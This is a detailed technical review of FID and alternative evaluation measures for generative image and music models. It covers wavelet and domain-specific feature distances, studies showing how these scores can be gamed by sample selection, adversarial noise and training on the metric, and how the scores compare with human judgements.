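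With images from StyleGAN3, a better score went with a worse classifier under all seven measures. The correlation in the wrong direction was 0.64 for the Fréchet distance with RETFound features and 0.69 for the other six measures. For the two diffusion models, better scores went with better classifiers, but the correlations were too weak to rule out chance with seven versions of each model. Training a network on retinal images therefore did not fix the problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest three possible causes: too little variety, too few difficult cases, and labels that do not match the images. They recommend judging such generators mainly by how well software trained on their images performs. That advice is more relevant to images made for training than to images made for people to look at.

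Comparisons with human judgement do not consistently favour specialised networks either. Bhat and colleagues asked two pathologists to order altered versions of tissue images by their similarity to an original. The pathologists' order correlated at 0.96 with the distances from each of two pathology networks, and at 0.95 with those from Inception-v3. The alterations included poor focus and compression, so this was a test of visible damage to real images. It did not cover the two generators on which the networks disagreed. Wu, Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Woodland and colleagues in which a network trained on radiology images matched human judgements of realism less well than one trained on ImageNet.

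In music, the choice of network greatly affected how well the distance agreed with listeners' ratings. The Fréchet Audio Distance applies the FID formula to features of sound, usually from VGGish, an audio classifier. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) compared VGGish with several alternatives, including audio compression networks and CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP that matches audio with text. Ten listeners rated the acoustic and musical quality of 300 ten-second clips, some from real recordings and some from three generators. Gui and colleagues computed a distance for each clip and correlated these distances with the ratings. The distances correlated best with both kinds of rating when computed from CLAP features, and poorly with both when computed from VGGish features.

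One of their examples suggests why a classifier can do badly. They ranked the clips in MusicCaps, a collection of music from YouTube videos, by their VGGish distance from the whole collection. Four of the five worst-scoring clips were bagpipe music. Bagpipes are also the sound that audio classifiers recognise most reliably out of 527 categories, so they may produce unusual features regardless of how well they are played.

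The score also depends on the reference set and the number of clips. MusicCaps is the usual reference, but its captions describe 39% of the clips as having low acoustic quality, so a generator can score well by resembling poor recordings. Like FID, the distance has a finite-sample bias, and this bias varies with the network. Papers introducing music generators typically did not state how many samples they used. Gui and colleagues recommend extrapolating the distance to unlimited samples, as Chong and Forsyth did for FID, and choosing the network and reference set to suit the purpose. Their listening test used only ten people, all recruited within Microsoft. It tested whether scores could predict the quality of single clips, so it does not show whether a different network would rank the generators differently.

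### Training a network for the field

Replacing the feature network with one trained on more relevant data can correct a misleading ranking. Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared two generators of celebrity faces: Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses features learned from ImageNet, and DDGAN, which combines a diffusion model with a GAN. Projected FastGAN had the better FID, 6.4 against 7.6, although its pictures contained more deformed faces and some floating heads. When they retrained Inception-v3 to recognise 40 facial attributes, DDGAN scored better, 3.1 against 5.6.

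However, retraining needs many labelled images. Veeramacheneni and colleagues tried it again on a dataset for recognising nutrient deficiencies in wheat and rye, which has only 3,600 photographs in seven classes. The retrained network did not learn useful features, and its ranking remained misleading.

A specialised network can also be sensitive to irrelevant changes. A tissue slide has no natural top, so turning a tile by 90 degrees should not matter. Rotation hardly changed the distance with CONCH, but with UNI2-h it had about half the effect of the most disruptive of the 25 alterations tested. Most of these networks also process each tile separately. Bhat and colleagues built two collections from the same mix of tiles, one with a single kind of tissue on each slide and the other with two kinds on each. The ordinary distance did not distinguish the two collections. With CHIEF, a network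 that combines the tiles of a slide into one feature vector, the distance was about 320 times larger, but it did not increase with a second slide-level network.

The main drawback of replacing the feature network is that results from different papers are no longer comparable. The distance between two halves of the same tissue collection was 14.7 with CONCH and 35.9 with UNI2-h. A reader who saw these numbers in separate papers might conclude that one generator was far better than the other. Using Inception-v3 in every paper keeps scores comparable, although it may suit tissue less well.

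### A fixed transform instead of a network

Veeramacheneni and colleagues avoid training data altogether. Their Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD) replaces the network with a wavelet transform, a fixed calculation that separates an image into coarse and fine detail. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. Replace the four values in each block with half their sum and three half-differences: between the rows, between the columns and between the diagonals. A block with 8 and 8 above 2 and 2 becomes 10, 6, 0 and 0.
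2. Collect the values of each type from all the blocks, which gives four images of half the width and height.
3. Repeat the process on every resulting image until there have been four rounds. This gives $4^4 = 256$ small images, called packets, each holding a different kind of detail.
4. Apply the FID formula to each packet separately, comparing real with generated images, and average the 256 distances.

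For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, each packet holds 16 by 16 values in three colours, or 768 numbers. Veeramacheneni and colleagues processed 1,923 images per second with FWD, compared with 526 with FID and 53 with DINOv2 features. Because FWD averages over packets, a researcher can also see which kinds of detail a generator gets wrong.

They compared Projected FastGAN with a rival on two sets of faces, the crop photographs and a set of satellite images. The rival was StyleGAN2 on FFHQ and DDGAN on the others. Each cell gives Projected FastGAN's score first and the rival's second, and lower is better:

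| Images | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 6.4 / 7.6 | 686 / 200 | 1.39 / 0.41 |
| FFHQ faces | 4.1 / 4.3 | 593 / 420 | 0.65 / 0.31 |
| Crops | 4.7 / 26.2 | 172 / 233 | 1.44 / 1.36 |
| Satellite images | 9.0 / 23.6 | 425 / 405 | 0.76 / 0.12 |

FID ranks Projected FastGAN first on all four datasets, while FWD ranks it last on all of them. Results with DINOv2 features match FWD's except on crops. Veeramacheneni and colleagues suspect that DINOv2's training images included few farm scenes, but they could not check because the training set is not public.

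A user study supported FWD's ranking on the two datasets it covered. People mistook DDGAN's celebrity faces for real more often than Projected FastGAN's, with error rates of 32.5% and 20%. On crops the difference was smaller, with rates of 57% and 50%. In a second study, both the participants and FWD ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 above three older versions, while FID and the DINOv2 distance gave version 1.5 a better score than 3.5.

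FWD's weakness comes from its transform, which only rotates the pixel values into new coordinates. Rotation doesn't change a Fréchet distance, so FWD is close to a Fréchet distance on raw pixels, except that it also ignores correlations between packets. Like FID, it compares only means and covariances, so images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the pixels of real faces would have a true FWD of zero, even though they would look like smeared, ghostly faces. Nothing in the calculation represents an eye or a hand, so a generator could make a serious mistake in either with little effect on the score.

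Veeramacheneni and colleagues suggest using FWD alongside the established measures. On 64-by-64 ImageNet images, FWD and FID both ranked BigGAN ahead of EDM, a newer diffusion model, while DINOv2 features gave the opposite order. The researchers found the DINOv2 result surprising because FID should perform best on ImageNet. Their user studies did not include these two generators, so there were no human judgments to compare with the scores.

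## What happens when the score itself is optimised

Most tests of FID measure the score of a set of images. Researchers can also change the images or the generator to push the score as low as possible, then check whether the images improved. If they did not, the score can fall for reasons unrelated to quality. This kind of test shows which misleading scores are possible, but not how often ordinary generators get them.

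### Matching the mix of ImageNet classes

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* argues that Inception-v3's features correspond closely to ImageNet classes, because only one layer separates them from the network's class predictions. This is a problem for photographs of faces, because ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. The researchers added one more face to a set of 49,999 generated by StyleGAN2 and calculated which parts of the added image affected FID most. These were typically outside the face, where the network had detected something like a seat belt or a bow tie. In generated images of cats, which ImageNet does cover, the most influential parts were on the animal much more often.

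The researchers then tested whether matching the classes alone would lower FID. For each class, they counted how many of 50,000 real images had it as their top prediction, and kept only that many generated images of that class. Across five datasets, FID fell by 8% to 11%, while the Fréchet distance with CLIP features fell by only 0.3% to 2.1%.

A stronger version selected images to minimise FID directly:

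1. Generate a large pool of candidates, usually 250,000, and compute their features.
2. Give each candidate a weight, and compute the weighted mean and covariance of the pool.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the FID as low as possible.
4. Draw 50,000 images from the pool, using the weights as probabilities and allowing repeats.

| Images | FID, random choice | FID, selected | CLIP distance, random choice | CLIP distance, selected |
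|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

FID fell by between 42% and 72% although the generator was unchanged, and the researchers could see no clear improvement in the pictures. The faces with the highest and lowest weights included realistic and flawed images in roughly equal proportions, so the selection had not simply removed the failures. The CLIP distance fell less, so the pictures may have improved slightly, but not by as much as the drop in FID implies.

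KID fell even further, by 87% to 96%, and so did a version of KID with a Gaussian kernel. Changing the formula therefore does not remove this weakness if the features still come from Inception-v3.

To see how much of the drop in FID came from the classes, the researchers repeated the selection using only each image's top few predicted classes. FID still fell steeply. It fell much less when they matched classes from the middle of the ranking.

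### A GAN helped by ImageNet pretraining

A generator could also match these classes by accident. Projected FastGAN probably does, because the ImageNet features in its discriminator may push the generator to reproduce the ImageNet classes detected in the real images. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* compares it with StyleGAN2 on FFHQ faces, using versions with roughly equal FID and similar recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted, and StyleGAN2's CLIP distance was about 40% lower. Veeramacheneni and colleagues' DINOv2 results for the same two GANs follow this pattern.

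The comparison shows that two generators can have the same FID but clearly different quality. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the two GANs also differ in architecture. The researchers recommend checking any FID improvement with a network that was not trained on ImageNet, especially when the generator was trained using ImageNet features.

Some researchers still defend FID for narrower purposes, partly on the advice of people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. A very high FID is a reliable sign of failed training, and FID tracks progress within one training run well. Improving FID by tuning a model's settings also generally leads to better pictures. FID is most likely to mislead when it is used to compare models with different architectures or training methods.

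### Small changes that move the scores

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) changed the pixels of images rather than selecting among them. They used a known weakness of neural networks, which is that a deliberately chosen change can greatly alter a network's output even when it is too small to see.

One attack altered each ImageNet photograph to move its feature vector as far as possible from the original, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929. With half the permitted change, it was 3,013. A similar attack reduced the photographs' Inception Score from 251 to 2.9.

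In another experiment, researchers started from random pixels and adjusted each image until its features were close to those of one particular photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05 on ImageNet and 9.94 on CIFAR-10. Noise images optimised for the Inception Score reached 94.9 at CIFAR-10's resolution, compared with 11.5 for the real CIFAR-10 images.

Each low-FID noise image imitates the features of a different photograph, so together the images reproduce much more of the feature distribution than its mean and covariance. They would probably also get good scores on KID and other measures based on the same features. Alfarra and colleagues instead proposed replacing Inception-v3 with a version trained to resist such attacks, and found the resulting score harder to manipulate.

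Ordinary generators are very unlikely to produce these patterns by chance. The danger is greater if someone trains a generator to minimise FID, because the training follows the same kind of gradient as the attack.

### Optimised noise and a test that detects it

Chen started with 512 noise images of 64 by 64 pixels and optimised them to match only the mean and covariance of real features. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out ImageNet photographs. A repeat on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise-like images and 76.0 for real ones.

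This result looks more damaging than it is because the experiment used only 512 images. At that sample size, the 58.6 for real photographs is almost entirely finite-sample bias. The noise images, like Chen's artificial features, avoided much of this bias because Chen fitted them to the sample used for scoring. In a standard evaluation with 50,000 images, real photographs score far lower, and 24.7 would be a poor result. The experiment does show that FID's proven insensitivity to anything beyond means and covariances can be exploited with actual images. KID estimates did not reveal the problem either, as they were close to zero for both the noise and the photographs.

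ZID, the label-shuffling test that detected Chen's two-peaked features, did distinguish them. For each of its three measures of similarity, ZID adds up the similarities within the real set and within the generated set. It then compares a weighted sum of the two totals, and the difference between them, with what random labels would give. The score combines the resulting six numbers and is high if any of them is extreme. With $B$ shuffles of the labels, the probability of a score at least this high by chance is estimated as

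$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the true labels}}{B + 1}.$$

With 499 shuffles, the held-out photographs scored 0.86 ($p = 0.328$), so a score that high could easily be due to chance. The noise scored 17.2, higher than in any shuffle, which gives $p = 1/500 = 0.002$. Chen treats this second $p$-value as descriptive only, because the noise images were fitted to the reference and are not an independent sample. In a separate check on 500 pairs of real samples, the test wrongly reported a difference for 4.8% of the pairs, close to the intended 5%.

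The $p$-value is less useful for ranking generators. Chen compared real images with the output of BigGAN at four settings and a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at three, and every test gave $p = 0.002$, the lowest value possible with 499 shuffles. Ranking therefore has to rely on the ZID score, which is comparable only between tests with the same number of images and the same features. ZID also depends on the feature network, so it could still fail to detect noise images whose features are close enough to those of real photographs.

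### The Fréchet distance as a training loss

The FID formula is differentiable, so a generator could in principle train on it directly. However, a reliable estimate of the covariance needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step typically uses between 64 and about 1,000. Calculating gradients through tens of thousands of images at every step would take too much computation.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by using many images to estimate the distance but far fewer to compute the gradient. Each time the generator makes 1,024 images, their features replace the oldest 1,024 in a queue of, for example, 50,000. The program computes the Fréchet distance between the features in the whole queue and those of the training photographs, then adjusts the generator using only the gradient from the newest images.

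A second version replaces the queue with running averages. If $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ is the mean of the new features and $M_{\text{batch}}$ is the average of their products, then

$$\mu_t = \beta \mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_t = M_t - \mu_t\mu_t^{\top}.$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the estimate.

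Yang and colleagues tested both versions on pMF-B, a small generator that makes an image in one step and started with an FID of 3.31. Training on single batches without a queue worsened its FID to 3.84. A queue of 5,000 lowered it to 1.05 and a queue of 50,000 to 0.89, but with 500,000 it rose to 1.22 because many of the stored features came from outdated versions of the generator. Running averages gave the best result, 0.81. The same method lowered the FID of the largest model in the family, pMF-H, from 2.29 to 0.72.

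The loss can also turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT-L normally needs 200 network evaluations per image, and with those it had an FID of 2.59. When Yang and colleagues ran it with only one evaluation per image, its FID was 292. Training on the Fréchet distance with Inception features lowered its one-evaluation FID to 0.77.

### Scoring below real photographs

Yang and colleagues also scored the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set. The photographs' FID was 1.68, more than twice that of the best generators. The score measures distance from the training set, not from real photographs in general, and the validation photographs have slightly different feature means and covariances. The generator had trained on the exact means and covariances used for scoring, so it could match them more closely than the validation photographs do, even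 with less realistic images.

A generator can pass this level without being trained on FID. Yang and colleagues measured FIDs of 1.01 for BAR-L and 1.16 for RAE-XL, which were trained on the same photographs by other methods.

Sampling error probably does not explain the gap, since both sets contained 50,000 images. Chen, Li and colleagues found that this sample size adds about 0.63 to the FID of ImageNet generators. If the bias is similar here, the true FID is about 0.1 for the best generator and about 1 for the validation photographs, which would mean that the two ImageNet collections differ. Yang and colleagues trained three families of models on Inception features, and the largest models in all three reached an FID of 0.72, which also suggests they were close to a floor set by the sample size.

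### An average over six networks

To reduce the dependence on Inception-v3, Yang and colleagues proposed dividing each Fréchet distance by the distance for validation photographs:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{distance from generated images to training images}}{\text{distance from validation images to training images}}.$$

They average this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, CLIP, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, on images with text). Validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower scores are better.

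They then trained pMF-B on Fréchet distances from different networks:

| Network used in training | FID | Six-network ratio | Ratio with CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
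| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID but cut the six-network ratio by more than half. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on the newer networks drew objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID. A researcher choosing by FID would have rejected the SigLIP2 model, even though it also scored much better when measured with CLIP, which none of the models had trained on.

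Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on which six networks they chose and still compares only means and covariances. They do not offer it as a replacement for human judges. The networks also contribute unequally to the average. For the starting model, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for about two-thirds of the total, while Inception-v3 accounts for 2%.

A model trained on three of the six networks has an advantage on half of the measure. After such training, pMF-H's six-network ratio improved from 6.87 to 1.89, a factor of 3.6. Its ratio on CLIP alone, which was not used in the training, improved from 11.68 to 5.77, a factor of 2. The improvement extends to CLIP, but the six-network average makes it look larger.

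### Better pictures from one start, noise from another

Training on Fréchet distances can improve a generator, according to human judges. In a study by Yang and colleagues, 17 participants cast 2,929 votes and preferred the pictures made after this training in all three families of generator tested. They still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures. These generators were trained on distances computed with SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together, so the study did not test training on FID alone. Yang and colleagues assessed that case by their own inspection, and judged that pMF-B improved but was not necessarily better than other generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5.

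Chen optimised the same kind of distance and got noise, but Chen could adjust all 6.3 million pixel values in the 512 images independently, and only the mean and covariance linked them to real photographs. Yang and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to make images, and changed it in very small steps. The network also produces every image from one set of weights, so it cannot adjust each picture separately. Under these conditions, reducing the distance apparently corrected real faults more often than it introduced hidden ones.

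A trained generator can still produce worse images if the optimisation is too aggressive. As a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with steps 100 times larger than usual. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for validation photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-network ratio worsened from 13.70 to 50.66.

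Longer training can cause a milder version of the same problem, which Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD*. They trained JiT-B, a smaller version of JiT-L, on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception-v3 ratio improved by 29.4%, but its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. In another test, they left pMF-B unchanged and optimised a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

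### Later work on Fréchet losses

To remedy this, Gao and colleagues add a feature network that keeps learning during training. As in a GAN, the two networks are trained against each other: the feature network to increase the distance between real and generated images, and the generator to reduce it. The feature network could increase the distance simply by making all its features larger, so they are rescaled to keep the variance of the real images approximately the same in every direction. JiT-B's FID was 0.79 with the rescaling but rose to 10.69 without it.

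They compared this method with the original loss on ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks that neither method had used as fixed training targets. The average ratio fell from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L, and from 2.69 to 2.50 for pMF-H. FID hardly changed, falling from 0.77 to 0.73 for JiT-L and from 0.77 to 0.74 for pMF-H. Anyone who measured only FID would therefore have missed most of JiT-L's improvement.

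Other researchers have started to use the loss as a finishing step. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes an optional final stage of 20,000 steps on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features. FID is not an independent check on a model trained this way, because the training loss applies the same formula to the same Inception features. Comparing the model's FID with that of a model trained without the loss would be unfair.

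Medical images allow a test that does not depend on any image score. Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, generated scans to help train software that outlines tumours, then tested the software on real patients' scans. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100% is a perfect match. On two sets of liver scans, training the generator on Fréchet distances raised tumour overlap from 46.9% to 52.3% and from 60.9% to 64.5%. On brain scans, the gains for two parts of the tumour were only 1.0 and 1.9 points, and altering real scans in ordinary ways, such as rotating and stretching them, worked slightly better than using generated scans.

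The liver results used features from MedDINOv3, a network trained on abdominal scans. Marshall and colleagues chose it because it performed best of four networks in the same kind of test, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. With Inception-v3 features, the overlap for liver tumours was 44.5% and 55.8%, lower than with the generator that had not been trained on Fréchet distances.

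## How the scores compare with human judgement and per-image quality

When image scores conflict, researchers often ask people which images are better. Human tests can show whether a lower FID corresponds to more realistic images. They cannot replace FID, because people judge images one or two at a time, while FID measures a whole set.

### How human tests work

In a real-or-fake test, each participant sees a mix of real photographs and images from one generator, and labels each one as real or fake. The result is the human error rate, the share of labels that are wrong. A higher rate is better for the generator, and at 50% people do no better than guessing.

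*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a standard procedure. Participants who pass a qualifying test judge 50 real and 50 generated images. Testing one model with 30 participants costs about $60.

They also built a timed version. It flashes images for half a second at first, shortens the exposure while a participant keeps answering correctly, and lengthens it after mistakes. It settles near the shortest exposure at which that person is right about 75% of the time. For celebrity faces, participants needed 439 milliseconds with a truncated StyleGAN and 364 with ProGAN, an earlier GAN. They recognised fakes from two other GANs at 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure available. The untimed test gave the same order and also separated the last two:

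| GAN | Human error rate | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | 50.7% | 131.7 | 0.005 |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| BEGAN | 10.0% | 67.7 | 0.056 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 3.8% | 43.6 | 0.046 |

On the celebrity images, FID ranks the most convincing faces last, with a score of 131.7. Truncation reduces variety, so a somewhat worse FID is expected, but this score is suspiciously high. KID usually agrees with FID, yet it ranks the same faces second. On FFHQ, the truncated StyleGAN had a slightly higher KID than these faces, 0.007, but an FID of only 13.8. The celebrity FID may therefore reflect a measurement problem.

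In a side-by-side test, people see two images made from the same prompt and choose the better one. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected over 500,000 of these choices through a public web application. Users wrote their own prompts and picked one of two images or declared a tie, and the application replaced the rejected image with a new one. These choices reflect realism, taste and how well an image fits the prompt. Side-by-side tests also become laborious with many models. Testing every pair of 41 models would take 820 comparisons, while a real-or-fake test needs one experiment per model.

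Neither kind of test detects a loss of variety, because participants judge single images. A generator that made excellent pictures of only one breed of dog could do well in either. The tests also fail to detect copying. A program that returned random training photographs would have an error rate of about 50%, since its images would be real. Borji adds that reviewers have their own biases and may not know what is realistic in fields such as medicine, and that results are hard to replicate because details such as the interface and pay differ between studies.

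### Human error rates for 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 automatic measures with human error rates. They tested 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on bedroom photographs. The generators included GANs, diffusion models, variational autoencoders, transformers and a flow model. With one deliberate exception, they used the version and settings that gave each model its lowest FID.

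At least 25 people judged each generator, and 1,036 people took part in all. Each participant practised on 40 images and then judged 200, half of them real, and saw the correct answer after every choice. The test phase produced about 207,000 answers.

Diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than other types of generator on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces, the only diffusion model among the nine generators did about as well as the GANs.

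FID often did not reflect these differences. On bedrooms, the diffusion model ADM and Projected GAN had nearly the same FID, 2.20 and 2.23, but their human error rates were 38.7% and 14.2%. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the 11 generators, 2.91, but the lowest human error rate, 15.3%. The diffusion model LDM had a worse FID, 4.29, but a human error rate of 30.9%.

The scores that Stein and colleagues published have the following correlations with human error rates. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, because a lower distance should go with a higher error rate.

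| Images | Generators | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| FFHQ faces | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

CIFAR-10 was an easy test, because the FIDs ranged from 1.79 to 48.29 and any reasonable measure could separate the best models from the worst. FID's correlation of −0.60 on faces comes largely from one variational autoencoder with an FID of 34.88 and an error rate of 8.8%. Without that model, the correlation is −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for DINOv2, and eight generators are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for either correlation. The results on ImageNet and bedrooms support Stein and colleagues' conclusion that DINOv2 features resolve the disagreement with human judges, but the results on faces do not.

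For any given network, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators almost identically. Precision was an unreliable guide to realism, even with DINOv2 features. On CIFAR-10, the flow had the highest precision of the 13 generators, 0.87, but people had the lowest error rate when telling its images from real ones, 8.8%. PFGM++ had a precision of 0.75 and a human error rate of 43.6%.

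### Variety, unusual photographs and copying

The GANs might have had better FIDs because their images were more varied, which participants could not judge. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. For a set of 100 images, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common. They calculated it separately for each class, using DINOv2 features.

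The training photographs had an average Vendi score of 15.9 per class, and images from DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, averaged 14.2. GigaGAN matched the variety of the training photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet only one of them had a better FID than its 4.16. A lack of variety therefore does not explain why FID undervalued diffusion models. This check is not fully independent of the case for DINOv2, because the Vendi score also used DINOv2 features.

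The deliberate exception was a second version of DiT-XL/2 with the guidance setting raised from 1.5 to 4. It had the highest human error rate on ImageNet, 33.0% compared with 28.6% for the ordinary version. Its Vendi score fell from 14.2 to 5.6, and its FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, the worst of the 11. The rise in FID correctly reflected a loss of diversity that participants could not see.

The DINOv2 distance rose only from 79 to 99, which still placed the guided version second. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this distance gives more weight to fidelity than to diversity, which could help it in a comparison with judges who cannot see diversity. But even without the guided version, the DINOv2 distance correlates more strongly with human error rates on ImageNet than FID does (−0.75 against −0.03).

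On ImageNet and FFHQ, participants were no more likely to mistake rare photographs for fakes than common ones. Such a bias would have counted against varied generators. On the other two datasets, rarity and rejection were weakly linked, which Stein and colleagues attribute to flawed training images, such as computer-rendered bedrooms.

Comparing the pixels of generated and training images showed that most CIFAR-10 generators produced exact copies, but gave no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on the other three datasets. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images were close reconstructions of training photographs. Good DINOv2 scores on the larger datasets are therefore unlikely to come from copying whole images, although this comparison could not detect a model that combined parts of several photographs.

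Automatic tests for copying did worse. Two of them gave nearly the same results when Stein and colleagues replaced the training images with test images, which the generators could not have copied.

### Why some features match people better

DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affected the distance under each network. The Inception-v3 distance usually depended most on a single object, while the DINOv2 distance depended most on the main objects and the structure of the rest of the scene. The DINOv2 distance also needs fewer images, with the same relative error at 20,000 as the Inception-v3 distance had at 50,000.

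Differences in the amount of training data do not fully explain these results. MAE was trained only on ImageNet, as Inception-v3 was, but its distances matched human judgement much better. SwAV, which like MAE was trained on ImageNet without labels, did relatively poorly, as did ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 after comparing nine networks on these same generators, so it may do less well on new ones. DINOv2 misranked generators in the user studies by Veeramacheneni and colleagues.

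*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) makes a more general objection that also applies to DINOv2 and CLIP. Recognising an object means ignoring texture, sharpness and other details of appearance, but people notice those details when they judge quality. If $q$ is the quality of an image $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is its feature vector, then

$$I(q; x) \ge I(q; \phi(x)),$$

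where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Features therefore cannot contain more information about quality than the image itself. The inequality is true of every network, however, and does not show how much information is lost. Jiralerspong and colleagues found the opposite problem for sharpness, since a barely visible blur changed the Fréchet distance far too much. Features can ignore some changes that people notice and exaggerate others that they don't.

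FID agrees better with human judgement on visible damage to photographs. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) tests a variant called 5cFID on PIPAL, a collection with about 1.13 million human judgements of images damaged by blur, noise, errors from sharpening or restoration software, and other distortions. Across 116 types of damage, 5cFID had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, with its sign reversed so that higher meant better. The agreement is moderately strong, but the test used altered photographs rather than images that a generator made from scratch.

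### Preferences in text-to-image work

Kirstain and colleagues found a much larger disagreement in 2023. They generated images for 100 COCO captions with three models based on Stable Diffusion, each at guidance settings of 3, 6 and 9. Friends and colleagues of the researchers ranked the nine images for each caption. The correlation between the win rates from these rankings and the win rates implied by FID was −0.90, so people mostly ranked images lower when they came from combinations of model and guidance setting with better FIDs.

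They suspected guidance was responsible. Strong guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people tend to like, but also less like COCO's amateur photographs. The nine settings came from only three models, so guidance alone could have produced most of the correlation. The experiment is strong evidence against using COCO FID to choose a guidance setting, but weaker evidence about comparisons between models.

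As an alternative, they trained PickScore, a version of CLIP adjusted to predict which of two images a user will choose. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores for how well two images suit a prompt, the predicted probability that the user chooses the first is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

With partial credit for ties, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing. In the test on COCO captions, its correlation with human win rates was 0.92. PickScore judges single images, so, like a human rater, it does not measure how varied a model's images are.

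*SDXL* (2023), which introduced a larger version of Stable Diffusion, reports a similar problem. On 10,000 captioned COCO images, SDXL had the worst FID of three Stable Diffusion versions but a slightly better CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions. The paper cites the result from Kirstain and colleagues and argues that people should judge such models. Jayasumana and colleagues later found that raters strongly preferred Muse images with a worse FID.

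### Splitting the distance by direction

Lee and Kim's *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* investigates why better images can have a worse FID. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions at each of eight settings between 15 and 50 sampling steps. More steps improved the average ImageReward, a learned score that predicts human preferences, but FID got worse.

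Their method uses the link between FID and optimal transport. If the cheapest way to turn the Gaussian for real features into the one for generated features moves a point $x$ to $T(x)$, the contribution of a direction $w$ of length 1 is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}(x - T(x)))^2\big].$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the FID. If every point has to move by 3 in one direction and by 1 in a perpendicular one, the two directions contribute 3² = 9 and 1² = 1, so the FID is 10.

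Lee and Kim chose the directions that contributed most to the FID of 14.6 at 50 steps. One direction accounted for 24% of it, and the next for 3.8%.

A direction among 2,048 features has no obvious meaning, so they used CLIP to interpret it:

1. Describe 24 photographic properties with pairs of opposite phrases, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene.
2. For each property, use CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each end.
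3. Subtract the average Inception features of one group from those of the other, which gives a direction for that property.
4. Find the combination of a few properties that best reproduces the direction in question.

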